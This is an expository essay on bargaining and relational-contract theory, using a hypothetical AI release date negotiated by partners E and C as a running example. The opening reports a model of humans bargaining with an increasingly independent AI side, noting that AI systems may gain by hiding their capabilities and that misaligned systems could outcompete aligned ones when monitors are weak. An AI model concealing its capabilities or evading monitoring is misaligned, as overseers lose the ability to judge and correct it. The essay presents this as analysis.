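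Humans can also gain leverage by imposing costs on the AI side if talks fail. But if those costs don't grow as fast as AI output, they matter less and less. Once the AI side is fully independent and humans can't impose costs, only alignment can keep humans as well off as before. The alignment this requires is at least

ks/(ks + b)

where k is capability, s is the share humans need and b is their payoff before AI. In Mohseni's units b is about 0.63, so if s is 0.2, the minimum is 0.76 at a capability of 10 and 0.97 at a capability of 100. The exact values depend on the units. The minimum approaches 1 only if the AI side's use for resources keeps growing relative to what humans need. If human productivity grows just as fast, alignment can stay well short of perfect.

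A promise made now would help both sides, but it has the same weakness as E's promise to C. In the model's two-period version, humans can stop the development of more capable AI after the first period. They do so if they expect worse terms in the second, even when continuing on other terms would benefit both sides. If the AI side could commit to a future share, humans would no longer have this reason to stop. Mohseni concludes that humans should build commitment devices while they still have leverage. Humans may also find it hard to know when to stop, because under some conditions even a well-aligned AI system gains by hiding how capable it is.

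Mohseni recalculates the agreement from current conditions in each period, regardless of earlier terms. Under the updating rule, humans who started with 30% of the resources would keep that share until independence passed 70%, and then their share would have to fall as independence rose. Limited commitment could therefore delay the decline but not prevent it, because the most that an unaligned AI side will give up doesn't depend on how the two sides bargain.

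Alignment may not last either. If AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, those that leave humans nothing will displace those that leave humans 20%, unless the expected penalty for leaving nothing is at least 20% of a system's resources. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 30% of their resources, the expected penalty is only 15%.

Mohseni assumes without deriving it that independence will rise with capability. If new tasks that need people keep appearing, AI systems may continue to depend on humans. Another objection is that AI systems that don't need humans might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that humans would then be no worse off than before AI, although the relationship would no longer be mutualism. But humans could keep what they have only if the AI systems had no use for the same land, energy and materials.

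## Self-enforcing agreements that the parties negotiate

The limited-commitment models explain why partners keep to a plan, but not how they negotiate it or what happens when one wants to change it. Theories of relational contracts, which are self-enforcing agreements that partners keep because they value the continuing relationship, are attempts to answer both questions. According to the survey *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, the term comes from legal scholars, notably Macaulay in 1963 and Macneil in 1978, who noticed that long-term relationships are often self-enforcing. Economists later analysed such relationships as repeated games.

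### When effort enforces itself

Jonathan Levin (2003) modelled a principal who repeatedly hires an agent whose effort no court can enforce. Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, use a simple version of this model. In each period the principal offers a wage and a bonus. If the agent accepts, it chooses an effort e, which costs the agent e² and brings the principal e + e². Their joint gain is therefore e, so more effort always benefits the pair. If the agent refuses, each gets its fallback payoff for that period, and they meet again in the next.

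An agent who takes the wage and does nothing saves e² today but puts future cooperation at risk. If the two fallback payoffs add up to σ, cooperation is worth e − σ per period. The strongest incentive gives all of this to an agent who has worked and none of it to one who hasn't. With a discount factor of δ, meaning that each period counts δ times as much as the one before, all future periods together count δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the current one. Effort is then self-enforcing if

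e² ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (e − σ)

With a discount factor of 1/2, the whole future counts exactly as much as today, and the condition becomes e² ≤ e − σ.

| Sum of fallback payoffs | Highest self-enforcing effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.25 | 0 |

Effort drops suddenly to zero because e − e² is never larger than 0.25. Suppose each party's fallback payoff is 0.125, and they share the joint payoff of 0.5 equally, so each gets 0.25. If one party's fallback rises to 0.135, the fallbacks sum to 0.26, no positive effort is self-enforcing, and the parties end up with 0.135 and 0.125. In most of the earlier examples a better fallback helped the party that had it, but here it cuts that party's payoff almost in half.

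### The same condition for a release date

Waiting can play the part of effort. Suppose E and C release one system after another, and each system counts half as much as the one before. C can pay E before each release, but E can take the money and release at once. Waiting x months costs E x². If F is the sum of the partners' fallback losses per system, the wait is self-enforcing if

x² ≤ F − x² − (12 − x)²

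The right-hand side is what the partners save on each future system by cooperating.

| Combined fallback loss | Release if a court enforces the deal | Release if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 134 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 108 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 100 | 6 months | about 5.2 months |
| 96 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 90 | 6 months | no agreement |

With enforceable side payments, fallbacks affected only who paid whom, as long as the combined fallback loss was above 72. Without enforcement, a better fallback for either partner can bring the release date forward, even though the partners can pay each other. For example, the release may come earlier if C finds a better alternative, although C is the partner who wants to wait. In the last row, E and C could save 18 per system by cooperating, but no promise to wait is credible.

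This assumes that there may always be another system. If both partners know which system is the last, they have the same problem as with monthly instalments and may never start. One remedy is to cooperate informally at first and sign a formal contract later. *Hybrid Contracting in Repeated Interactions* (Ganglmair, Klix and Shin, 2025) shows that in relationships of limited length, this can prolong cooperation and make it possible in more settings.

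### Why the standard theory leaves bargaining no role

Levin's condition gives the most effort the parties could sustain, but not whether they will sustain it or how they will divide the gain. With a discount factor of 1/2 and fallbacks of zero, an equilibrium exists for every pair of non-negative average payoffs that adds up to 1 or less. Levin and most later economists selected the equilibria with the largest joint payoff, reasoning that the parties would want them. Miller and Watson object that this leaves the choice to the analyst, when a theory of contracting should explain how the parties choose.

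Negotiations matter little in the standard theory. The set of possible payoffs stays the same if the agent makes the offers, if there are no offers at all, if the wage is voluntary instead of enforceable, or if the parties stay together after a refusal.

A principal who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer may still be unable to claim the whole gain. Suppose the joint payoff is 1 and the parties expect a plan that gives the agent 0.8. If the principal offers less, the agent does no work, and from the next period they follow a plan that leaves the principal with only its fallback payoff. The principal foresees this and offers the agent 0.8, so the right to make the offer does not increase the principal's payoff.

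Miller and Watson prove that adding the assumption that the parties always carry out self-enforcing agreements does not rule out any payoffs. The parties might never reach a better agreement, because their plan can reward whoever rejects an unexpected offer and punish whoever made it. A theory of negotiation therefore needs to limit what can happen after talks fail.

### A threat point inside the relationship

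In 2013 Miller and Watson proposed a theory called contractual equilibrium, which adds three axioms to the standard model.

Under the "no-fault disagreement" axiom, what happens after talks fail can't depend on who made the offer, what the offer was, or what anyone paid that day, so nobody can punish a partner for making a proposal. What happens can still depend on earlier events, such as whether the agent worked in the last period.

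Under "internal agreement consistency", the parties can agree to act as if their history had been different. Suppose the agent has shirked, and their plan calls for a punishment that hurts them both. They can instead agree to a payment that settles accounts and carry on as if the agent had worked, and they then keep to that agreement.

Under "Pareto external agreement consistency", the parties can switch to an entirely new plan, choosing any that has the highest joint payoff among the plans that satisfy the other two axioms.

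Together the axioms create a threat point for each round of talks, which is what the parties would get if they stayed together and followed their existing plan for disagreement. The parties have designed this stalemate payoff themselves. The Nash solution then divides the gain from agreement, and each party's procedural power equals its chance of making the offer.

To see how much effort this allows, let both fallback payoffs be zero and let p be the agent's procedural power. Suppose first that the agent worked in the last period. If talks fail now, the agent does nothing, the principal pays nothing, and they talk again next period as if the agent had just worked. They therefore lose one period's joint gain, e. If they agree, they keep this gain and the agent gets a share p of it. An agent who keeps working gets an average of pe per period.

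If the agent has shirked and talks fail, it must work one period without pay before returning to good terms. Even without an agreement, it would work as hard as the plan allows, so an agreement would add nothing for the parties to share. At the highest sustainable effort, the agent's loss from the unpaid period exactly offsets the value of returning to good terms, so an agent that has shirked gets an average payoff of zero.

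Working today therefore raises the agent's future payoff by pe per period, and effort is self-enforcing if

e² ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × pe

Miller and Watson find that the highest such effort is p × δ/(1 − δ), where p is the agent's procedural power and δ is the discount factor. When δ is 1/2, this effort equals p, so it reaches Levin's maximum of 1 only if the agent makes every offer. If the principal makes every offer, the agent does no work and the principal gets nothing. Procedural power therefore determines both the size of the gain and who gets it.

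This can reverse the effect of procedural power on a release date. Suppose E owns the systems, so if negotiations break down, release is immediate and the losses are 0 for E and 144 for C. Each system again counts half as much as the one before.

| E's procedural power | Release after | C pays E | E's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 months | 72 | 36 | 36 |
| 1/4 | 4 months | 32 | 16 | 48 |
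| 1/10 | 2 months | 8 | 4 | 36 |
| 0 | 0 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Less procedural power for E makes the release earlier here, whereas it made the release later when E and C bargained over a single date without side payments. If E's procedural power is 1/4, waiting 6 months lowers its payoff by 36, but its share of the gain from the next system would be only 72/4 = 18. E would do better to take C's money and release at once, so C can't buy more than 4 months of delay. C would like to promise E a larger reward, but both know that C will bargain the payment down when the time comes.

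The result depends on the parties having different plans for disagreement after good and bad conduct. If they always separated for the period when talks failed, as in Levin's model, they would reach the same agreement whether or not the agent had worked, so the agent would have no reason to work. Miller and Watson therefore advise partners to agree explicitly on what will happen if later talks fail. For example, E and C might agree that if talks fail after E kept its last promise, E may release at once, with no effect on later payments. They might also agree that if talks fail after E broke its promise, E must wait once without payment before C pays it again.

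I doubt many real partners have anything so precise, but a weaker version seems common enough, in which a partner who has behaved badly has to make up for it first.

 

The formula also covers only fallbacks of zero. Miller and Watson leave better fallbacks to future research because such fallbacks have two opposing effects. An attractive fallback limits what the parties can demand of each other while they stay together, but it also gives them another arrangement to use during periods of disagreement. The source of procedural power is an open question too. One suggestion is that social norms assign it in the way that maximizes the joint gain, which in this model would mean giving all of it to the agent.

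### Promises that lapse

In contractual equilibrium, the parties' history always affects their talks. Goldlücke and Kranz (2023), in *Reconciling Relational Contracting and Hold-up*, assume instead that new talks begin with probability ρ at the start of each period. When they do, all earlier promises and breaches stop mattering, and the Nash solution divides the gains according to the parties' current fallbacks and procedural power. Otherwise the old agreement stays in force. Goldlücke and Kranz call the result a repeated negotiation equilibrium.

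Goldlücke and Kranz interpret the random restart as a successful attempt to reopen the agreement. At any time, at least one party has nothing to lose by trying, so somebody always does. ρ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and 1 − ρ measures how well the parties' institutions allow them to ignore such attempts. For E and C, a restart might follow a change of leadership at either company.

Older theories of renegotiation let a party block any change that would leave it worse off than the existing agreement. *Relational Contracting, Repeated Negotiations, and Hold-Up* (Kranz, 2013) drops this protection, so the party that the old promise favoured usually loses something in new talks. In the earlier example of three releases, restarting talks before the third would move the date from month 5.83 back to month 6, because E's offer would no longer stand.

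When the parties face the same situation in every period, the chance of a restart, ρ, has the same effect as impatience. Goldlücke and Kranz prove that one can replace the discount factor δ with δ(1 − ρ) and otherwise use the standard theory. This is because the agent's good conduct is rewarded only while the agreement lasts. After a restart, an agent who worked gets the same terms as one who shirked.

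In Levin's model with a discount factor of 1/2, a 20% chance of a restart lowers the effective discount factor to 0.4. When the fallbacks are zero, the highest effort falls from 1 to 2/3. The fallback sum at which cooperation ends falls from 0.25 to about 0.167. Fallbacks that sum to 0.1875 therefore allow no effort, though they would allow an effort of 0.75 without the chance of a restart.

If E owns the systems, the partners can still wait 6 months as long as the chance of new talks in each period is at most 1/3. If the chance is 60%, they can wait only 4 months, and if new talks are certain every period, E releases at once. E's procedural power affects how much C pays after new talks, but not when E releases.

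The theory differs more from the standard one when today's actions change tomorrow's fallbacks. With no restarts, a party may gain by making itself very vulnerable straight away, because the threat of a harsher punishment makes more cooperation possible. With restarts, its partner could use that vulnerability to get better terms. Goldlücke and Kranz find that parties then become vulnerable in small steps, and only while the gains are large enough. They also find that parties may buy weapons to improve their position in later talks, which is wasteful and doesn't happen under the standard theory's best equilibria. (The same worry can make a partner invest too little before the talks.)

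A weakness of the theory is that sometimes no equilibrium exists. In one example, two players who both cooperate once move permanently to a "paradise" where each gets 2 per period. Until then, a player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 3 for that period. With a discount factor of 1/2 and a restart probability above 1/3, the players can cooperate today only if they expect not to cooperate after the next restart. But they will face the same situation then, so expecting to cooperate and expecting not to are both inconsistent. Goldlücke and Kranz prove that this problem can't arise when the situation never changes, and they offer a weaker version of the concept that always has a solution.

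### Sharing a cost without a contract

A promise can also survive because new talks are inconvenient. In *Essays on Cooperation*, a University of Hamburg dissertation, Pieters (2019) models two parties who repeatedly pay for something that benefits both. They can agree in advance on how to share the cost, but either can reopen the question at any time. His example is the European Union's budget. Member states pay most of it as a fixed percentage of national income and have seldom changed this rule, although no supranational court could enforce it. The best-known exception is the rebate Margaret Thatcher won for Britain in 1984.

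Suppose E and C together pay 100 a year to monitor their system after its release. Neither would pay for it alone, so without an agreement there is no monitoring and each gets zero. Each round of talks takes time and effort worth 5 to each partner. Each partner's benefit from monitoring changes from year to year, and new talks would divide that year's gain equally. E would therefore pay 50 plus half the amount by which its benefit exceeds C's.

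Under their standing rule, each pays 50. In a year when monitoring is worth 74 to E and 66 to C, new talks would reduce C's payment to 46. That saves C only 4, less than the talks would cost it, so C keeps to the rule. If the benefits are 80 and 60, new talks would reduce C's payment to 40, so C asks to renegotiate.

Pieters keeps the fallbacks at zero, but a better fallback would work in the same way. Suppose monitoring is worth 70 to each partner and E can get a net benefit of 8 from another service. New talks would reduce E's payment by 4, and the rule stays in place. If the other service is worth 12, the reduction is 6 and E reopens talks. Small changes in a fallback therefore do not change what the partners do.

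The rule can also make cooperation possible. In a year when monitoring is worth 52 to each partner, the total gain is only 4, while talks would cost 10 in all. Without a rule, the partners wouldn't negotiate and nobody would monitor the system, whereas with it each pays 50 and gains 2.

If the partners are equally strong and risk-neutral, they choose the rule that matches the average result of future talks. This rule also keeps new talks as rare as possible. Differences in the cost of talking shift the rule. For example, if a round of talks costs E 2 and C 8, E pays 47 and C pays 53, because E would otherwise reopen the question more often.

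A difference in procedural power affects the payment twice when partners negotiate a rule in advance. Suppose monitoring is worth 75 to each partner for two years, and E has an exponent of 0.8. In yearly talks, E would agree to pay 35. If they negotiate a rule in advance, E also claims 80% of the savings from avoiding those talks, and pays only 32. C's share of the savings is 2 a year, or 4 in total. If negotiating the rule costs C 5, C will refuse to negotiate. E would do better to commit itself beforehand to paying 35. The rule would then save C 10 in total, and both partners would gain.

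Pieters considers two punishments that might deter the partners from reopening the rule. In the first, both partners go back to reopening it whenever it suits them. This hurts them both, so they would agree to skip the punishment. The second favours the injured party, which solved this problem in the village insurance model. Pieters finds that it fails here because, in a year when reopening would save the offender a lot, that certain saving is worth more than avoiding another spell of punishment later.

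He also tested a version of the model on 168 people, who worked in pairs to fund a project under a standing rule of equal contributions. When the model predicted that they would keep to the rule, they did so 87% of the time. When reopening the rule would have been profitable, they still kept to it 27% of the time. So people kept to the rule somewhat more than self-interest would suggest. But the experimenter had imposed the rule, so the result can't show how much more people would do to keep a promise they had made themselves.

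### Where the theories disagree

| Theory | What a promise changes | Effect of more procedural power for one party | Effect of a slightly better fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin's model | Which of many possible plans the parties follow | None on the set of possible payoffs | Less effort, or no cooperation |
| Contractual equilibrium | What happens if later talks fail | A different effort and division | Not settled |
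| Repeated negotiation, unchanging situation | What the parties do until talks restart | A different division only | Less effort, and new terms after a restart |
| Burden-sharing rule | Whether the parties need new talks | A rule that favours the stronger party | None, unless it justifies the cost of talks |

Contractual equilibrium and repeated negotiation differ most sharply in their predictions about procedural power. Suppose the discount factor is 1/2, fallbacks are zero, and the principal gains the right to make three quarters of the offers instead of half. Contractual equilibrium predicts that effort will fall from 0.5 to 0.25, while repeated negotiation predicts that effort will stay the same and the principal will get a larger share. A company that changed only who proposes terms to its suppliers could provide a test.

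The theories also differ on what follows a broken promise. Suppose E takes C's payment and releases at once. In contractual equilibrium, E can't get back on good terms until it has waited once without pay. Under repeated negotiation, the breach would not affect new talks, so C would pay E as much as if E had waited. In the burden-sharing model, a partner who abandons the rule for a year bears only the cost of that year's talks, and the rule is available again the next year.

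These theories also make it harder to infer weights from a release date. In the contractual-equilibrium example, E and C released after 4 months because E's position was weak. Both would have preferred month 6 with a suitable payment, but E couldn't trust C to keep rewarding it for waiting that long. Month 4 was therefore not on the Pareto frontier that side payments made possible. Applied to that date, the earlier formula gives E's losses twice the weight of C's, which would suggest that E had a strong fallback or bargaining position. But the implied weight of 1/3 for C results from a lack of trust between the partners, not from how much each one's preferences counted.

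## Control of the system after a split

The examples so far have assigned E and C their fallback losses. In a real partnership, those losses depend heavily on who can use the system after the partners separate. E can release the system the same day if it leaves with a working copy, but has to wait if C holds the only copy. Property-rights theory explains how this kind of control affects a bargain and the work that partners do before they bargain.

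### What ownership adds to a fallback

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) give the example of a publisher who has ordered a fixed number of copies from a printer and then learns that another print run would be profitable. Their contract doesn't mention a second run, so whoever owns the press decides. The run will probably go ahead, since both can gain from it, but a printer who owns the press can refuse, and so will get more of the profit than if the publisher owned it.

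As in Coase's argument, bargaining costs nothing in the model, so the parties reach an efficient decision regardless of who owns which assets. The parties split the gain from agreement equally. Owning another asset increases a party's bargaining power only by improving what it would get without a deal.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce ownership of an asset to a single right, the right to exclude other people from it. Nobody can own staff, but staff who need an asset for their work have a reason to please whoever can exclude them from it.

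Model weights, the learned numbers that determine how an AI system behaves, don't fit this definition well because anyone with access can copy them. If E and C each have a copy, neither can exclude the other, so E can release the system even if C objects. Two copies therefore have much the same effect as ownership by E. C can block a release only if E lacks a complete copy or a court would forbid E to use its copy.

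Computing power is closer to an ordinary asset, since the owner of a data centre can cut off a former partner. If E can rent similar capacity within a week, losing access to C's is a nuisance, but if it can't, C has nearly a veto even though E holds the weights.

Staff can leave with what they know, but may need the weights or the computing power to use it. A licence's value after a split depends mainly on whether it outlasts the partnership. A permanent licence to release the system gives E the same fallback as owning it, while a licence that ends with the partnership gives E nothing. Grossman and Hart make a similar distinction between independent insurance agents, who own their client lists, and employed agents, who don't, even if the insurer pays both in the same way.

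Hart and Moore also argue that the same person should own assets that are useless apart, such as the hull and the galley of a yacht. If the hull and galley have different owners, anyone who needs the yacht must reach a deal with both. Model weights and computing power are like this only when no other suitable computing power is available.

### Two control cases

Suppose E can release the system alone after a split. It would do so at once, so C would lose 144. E would get the date it wants but would have to manage without C's contribution, which costs it 12.8. The product of the gains is

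(12.8 − x²)(144 − (12 − x)²)

It is largest at month 2, where E gains 8.8 and C gains 44. C's implied weight is 8.8/52.8, or 1/6.

If C alone can block release after a split, the losses are reversed. C would hold the system back for the full year and lose 12.8, while E would lose 144. The partners then agree to release it in month 10, and C's implied weight is 5/6. The table also includes a case in which release needs both partners' consent and each would lose 100 if they split without releasing the system.

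| Control after a split | E's fallback loss | C's fallback loss | Release without payments | Payment if they release after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E can release alone | 12.8 | 144 | 2 months | C pays E 65.6 |
| Both must consent | 100 | 100 | 6 months | None |
| C can block alone | 144 | 12.8 | 10 months | E pays C 65.6 |

Changing only who controls the system moves the date by eight months. If the partners can make side payments, control again determines only who pays, which is the case Grossman and Hart studied.

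### Why release is not like ordinary trade

C still cares when the system comes out after a split, so it can't ignore what E does next, as a supplier and a customer usually can after they part. If C would lose 100 after a split whatever E did, they would agree to release the system at about 2.8 months. Because E would release at once, C's fallback loss is 144, which brings the agreed date forward to month 2. Control of the system therefore helps E both by improving its own fallback and by worsening C's.

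Release may also be irreversible. E can shut down a service that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall published weights once other people have copies. The threat of worse terms on the next system might still deter E from releasing early. If the threat fails, carrying it out would not reduce C's loss on this system.

C can lift a block on any day, so the partners can keep talking while it is in place, whereas E's release would end the talks. Under the outside-option principle, a party's exit payoff only limits the agreement. Suppose both partners would lose 100 in a stalemate and E could leave and release at a loss of 12.8. C would then only need to offer E a date with that same loss, which is about 3.6 months instead of 2. Because blocking produces the stalemate, the power to block is more likely to belong in the threat point, so it may be worth more in negotiations than an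 equally strong power to release.

### Hold-up

Control also affects what the partners do before they bargain. Hold-up occurs when someone forgoes a worthwhile investment because they expect somebody else to capture part of the return.

In an example from Hart and Moore, a chef on a luxury yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the consent of both the skipper and the tycoon. Splitting the 240 equally three ways would give the chef 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. A tycoon who owns the yacht can replace the skipper, so the chef splits the 240 only with the tycoon. He gets 120 and learns the cuisine.

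E and C can face the same problem. Suppose C can spend 20 now on a testing programme that will be worth 5 to C for each month of testing before release, and nothing if the system is never released. The programme moves the date with the smallest combined loss from month 6 to month 7.25 and cuts that loss from 72 to 38.9. The saving of 33.1 is more than the 20 spent, so the programme is worth the cost.

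If the partners can pay each other, C gets half of what the programme adds under their agreement, plus half of what it adds to C's own fallback. When E can release alone, E would leave no time for testing after a split, so the programme adds nothing to C's fallback. C gets 16.6 and doesn't invest. When C can block release, C would test for 12 months after a split, and the programme would add 60 to its fallback. C's return is then 16.6 + 30 = 46.6.

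| Control after a split | C's return with payments | C's return without payments |
|---|---|---|
| E can release alone | 16.6 | about 10 |
| Both must consent | 16.6 | about 29 |
| C can block alone | 46.6 | about 58 |

The second column shows the case where C can't buy a later release date. When E can release alone, C expects to be overruled after only about two months of testing, so it doesn't invest.

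C's return of 46.6 creates the opposite problem, overinvestment. C would spend 40 on a programme that saves only 33.1, because the programme also strengthens C's position against E. Grossman and Hart's model allows for this. Hart and Moore rule it out by assuming that an investment always adds most when everybody cooperates.

A partner may also spend money only to improve its fallback. Suppose E can release alone and could cut its fallback loss from 12.8 to 3.1 by duplicating some of C's work. Without payments, this would move the agreed date from month 2 to month 1, which would lower E's loss by 3 and raise C's by 21. E would therefore gain by spending 2 on the duplicate work, even though nobody will use it if they agree. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) mention extensions of the theory in which taking assets away from someone improves their incentives, for instance by discouraging this kind of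 spending.

These results depend on the bargaining rule. Under the outside-option principle, E gets exactly its exit payoff when it can release at a loss of 12.8, and C keeps any further savings. C would then receive the full 33.1 from the testing programme and invest, even though E controls the release.

They also assume that C must finish investing before the talks begin. Che and Sákovics (2019), in *To trade, or not to trade, that is the question*, let a party invest at any time until the parties agree or the talks collapse. If C hasn't invested yet, E expects it to do so later and offers terms that reflect the cost C would save by settling now, so C gains little by delaying the investment. When a collapse is unlikely enough, C is willing to invest as long as investing and agreeing is better than doing neither.

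With a shared veto, C would lose about 39 if it invested and agreed, including the 20 it spends, and 100 if it did neither. It would therefore be willing to invest, contrary to the table. Che and Sákovics conclude that contracts which make failure worse for the parties can protect investment, and that this can make joint ownership a good arrangement. Their argument suits a partnership in which the talks can last, but it is less convincing when E can end them by releasing the system.

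### When both partners care about the result

Hart and Moore find that if only one party invests, that party should own the assets. Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, show that this rule can fail for a public good, which benefits both parties even if one of them stops taking part.

In their example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that has money but cannot make the improvement. No contract can specify the improvement in advance.

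If the government owns the school and has already improved it, the government will carry on whether or not the charity pays, so the charity gets its 5 without contributing. The government foresees this and doesn't invest, since it would spend 2 to get 1. If the charity owns the school, it still needs the government's help to finish the improvement, so both would get nothing without a deal. They split the total value of 6 equally, and the government gets 3 for its 2. The charity should therefore own the school, although the government is the only investor.

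More generally, Besley and Ghatak find that the party that values a public good more should own it, regardless of who invests. This holds only if the owner can't hand the project back. If the charity could return the school after the government had invested, it would again get 5 for nothing, and the government would again refuse to invest. *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods Reconsidered*, a later discussion paper, finds that the party that values a public good more should still own it under the outside-option principle, whereas the best owner of a private good often depends on the bargaining rule.

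If E does the safety work and C values safety more, the same reasoning favours giving C control. After a split, C would benefit from E's work on the system even if E owned it, so E would find it hard to get C to pay. But E and C also disagree about the date, and Besley and Ghatak show that such disagreements can overturn their result, as when an owner chooses a design the other party dislikes, such as a religious curriculum.

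Suppose the improvement in the school example costs 3 and is worth 4 to the government, and that each party, as owner, would choose a curriculum that leaves the other with only a tenth of its value. If the government owns the school, it invests, because it gets at least 4. If the charity owns it, the total value is 5 + 0.4, the government's half is 2.7, and it doesn't invest. In this case the government should own the school, even though it cares less. A release date is a design choice like the curriculum, so C's greater concern for safety isn't enough to show that C should control the release.

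Francesconi and Muthoo (2011), in *Control Rights in Complex Partnerships*, study goods that are only partly public. They measure this by α, the fraction of its benefit that a party without control would lose in a breakdown, which runs from 0 for a pure public good to 1 for a private one. In the original school example, the government as owner would get 1 + 2.5α, since the charity would now pay something to avoid exclusion. This covers the cost of 2 once α is above 0.4. When α is above 0.8, it also exceeds the 3 that the government gets when the charity owns the school, so the investor should have control after all.

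If E and C publish the system's weights, neither can exclude the other from using them, and α is close to 0. If they offer the system only as a service, whoever runs it can cut the other off, and α may be close to 1. The best allocation of control may therefore depend on how they plan to release the system.

When both parties' investments are similarly important, Francesconi and Muthoo find that the party with the higher valuation should have control if α is very small. At intermediate values of α, the party with the lower valuation should have control because it needs the extra bargaining power, while the other party will invest anyway. When α is large, they should share authority, with the larger share going to the party with the lower valuation.

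Sharing here means that each party decides some matters alone, not that both can veto everything. Francesconi and Muthoo assume there are many equally important decisions. E and C could divide decisions about testing and customers, but they can't easily divide the decision about a single release date.

Halonen-Akatwijuka (2010), in *Nature of Human Capital, Technology and Ownership of Public Goods*, shows that if the partners are indispensable, the best owner depends on the technology and the nature of their skills, as well as on who values the good more.

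### Remedies and what they do to both fallbacks

Partners who can't write a contract for the right date may still be able to write one about what happens after a split. The table shows four changes to the case in which E can release alone, assuming the partners don't pay each other to move the date.

| Arrangement | E's fallback loss | C's fallback loss | Agreed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| E can release alone | 12.8 | 144 | 2 months |
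| Shared veto | 100 | 100 | 6 months |
| Escrow that opens at month 6 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 6 months |
| E can give access to a quarter of users alone | 78.2 | 111 | about 5.2 months |
| E can release alone for a fee of 65.6 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 6 months |

A shared veto protects C by making E's fallback much worse. But if the talks fail, the combined loss is 200 instead of 156.8. Hart and Moore argue that no more than one person should have a veto over an asset, because a second veto reduces what the parties can do without each other and so weakens their incentives to invest. Their argument concerns investments in people's skills. They note that joint ownership may be better when two people build a physical asset to sell, because a sole owner could keep all the proceeds. Weights resemble such an asset, since C's past work stays in them after C has left.

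Besley and Ghatak find that joint ownership of a public good strengthens the incentives of the party that cares less about the good and weakens those of the party that cares more. Joint ownership can therefore be the best arrangement when the work of the party that cares less matters much more than the other party's work.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the only complete copy of the weights and hands it over under conditions set in advance. If the third party would give both partners a copy at month 6 after a split, each partner would lose 36 because of the date and 12.8 because it would have to work without the other. Both partners' fallbacks are better than under a shared veto. The escrow date has a large effect on the bargain. If the escrow opened at month 4, the partners would agree to a release after about 4.3 months.

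Escrow can also solve the hold-up problem. If C can keep testing while the third party holds the weights, its testing programme would be worth 30 after a split. With payments, C's return is half of 33.1 plus half of 30, or about 31.6. This covers the cost of 20 but does not exceed what the programme saves. The result fits Grossman and Hart's finding that investment is nearly efficient when the parties would act almost the same with or without an agreement. But the third party, like a court, needs a condition it can check, such as a date.

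Under staged access, the system reaches a few users first and others later. In the table's example, E can open it to a quarter of users alone but needs C's consent to reach the rest, and losses are proportional to the number of users. E's fallback is worse than under full control, and C's is better. Each new stage gives E more bargaining power, moving the agreed date to about 4.4 months when E's share reaches a half and about 3.4 months when it reaches three quarters. C can respond to a breach by withholding the next stage, though the last stage has the same weakness as a last instalment. Staging also fails if the first users receive the weights, because any of them could then pass on the whole system.

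An option contract lets one partner act alone at a price. In *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, Lerner and Malmendier (2008) examine 580 biotechnology agreements, typically between a large drug company that funds the research and a small firm that does it. The small firm might use the money for its own projects or for academically interesting work. The drug company ALZA and its funder Ciba-Geigy quarrelled over outside collaborations and publications by ALZA's scientists, and ended their partnership in 1981.

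In Lerner and Malmendier's model, the funder can end the agreement at any time and take broad rights to the research. This worsens the researchers' fallback, because they would lose the side discoveries that made other work tempting. The funder must pay when it ends the agreement, which discourages it from doing so merely to take those rights. As the model predicts, agreements included this option more often when the parties had not identified a specific product to develop, since such research is harder to describe in a contract. The pattern was stronger among research firms that were short of money, though the difference from firms with plenty of cash was not statistically significant.

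E and C could agree that E may release the system alone if it pays C a fee of 65.6. A court can check whether E has released the system and paid the fee, without deciding which date was right. The fee makes E's fallback worse and C's better by the same amount, and it moves the agreed date from month 2 to month 6, even though E never pays it if they agree on a date.

The fee improves C's fallback only if money can compensate C for an early release. If C's staff think no payment can, C's fallback loss stays at 144. The fee still deters E, whose fallback loss rises to 78.4, but the agreed date is then only about 4.6 months.

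## Evidence from households, experiments and AI agents

Every example so far started with numbers for the losses. Researchers who study real partnerships have to infer those numbers, and the weights, from what people buy, how many hours they work and, in a laboratory, how they divide a sum of money. Much of the evidence comes from couples, who make joint decisions for years with few enforceable contracts.

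### Inferring weights from clothes and free time

A household survey usually records how much a family spent, but not who ate the food or used the heating. Clothing is an exception, because most items are clearly for a man or a woman. *Gender inequality in expenditure* (2025) uses spending on clothing to estimate how much of a British household's resources goes to each type of adult.

In a much simplified version of the method, suppose each spouse spends 5% of the money they control on their own clothes. If a couple spends £12 a week on her clothes and £8 on his, she controls £240 and he controls £160, so her share is 60%.

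To turn this share into a weight, a researcher has to assume how payoffs rise with spending. If each spouse's payoff is the logarithm of their own consumption, the weight equals the share, so hers is 0.6. If the payoff is the square root, the same share implies a weight of 0.55. Tastes matter even more. If she spends 7.5% of her money on clothes, then £12 means she controls £160, the same as he does, and the weights are equal.

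*Estimating intra household sharing from time use data* (2024) uses private leisure instead, which is free time spent without other household members. Among working couples in the UK with no children at home, women had about 45% of the household's resources on average. Their share was higher if they earned more or lived with a less educated man. Bargaining theory predicts this, but whatever makes a woman well paid may also affect which partner she chooses.

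Voena (2017), in *Household Decisions and Female Empowerment*, lists estimates from other countries and warns that they rest on strong theoretical assumptions. Women's consumption was 47% of the total in the United States between 1968 and 1993. In Malawi, women received 30% of private spending and men 49%. Averages can also hide large differences between households. In a Danish survey of spending that benefited only one spouse, wives' average share was close to half, yet in half of the households one spouse received at least twice as much as the other.

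These shares don't show whether a better fallback causes a larger weight. To test that, researchers look for something that affects the spouses' bargaining positions but not their preferences or joint budget. *Marriage Market, Divorce Legislation, and Household Labor Supply* (Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix, 2002) calls this a distribution factor.

### The British child-benefit reform

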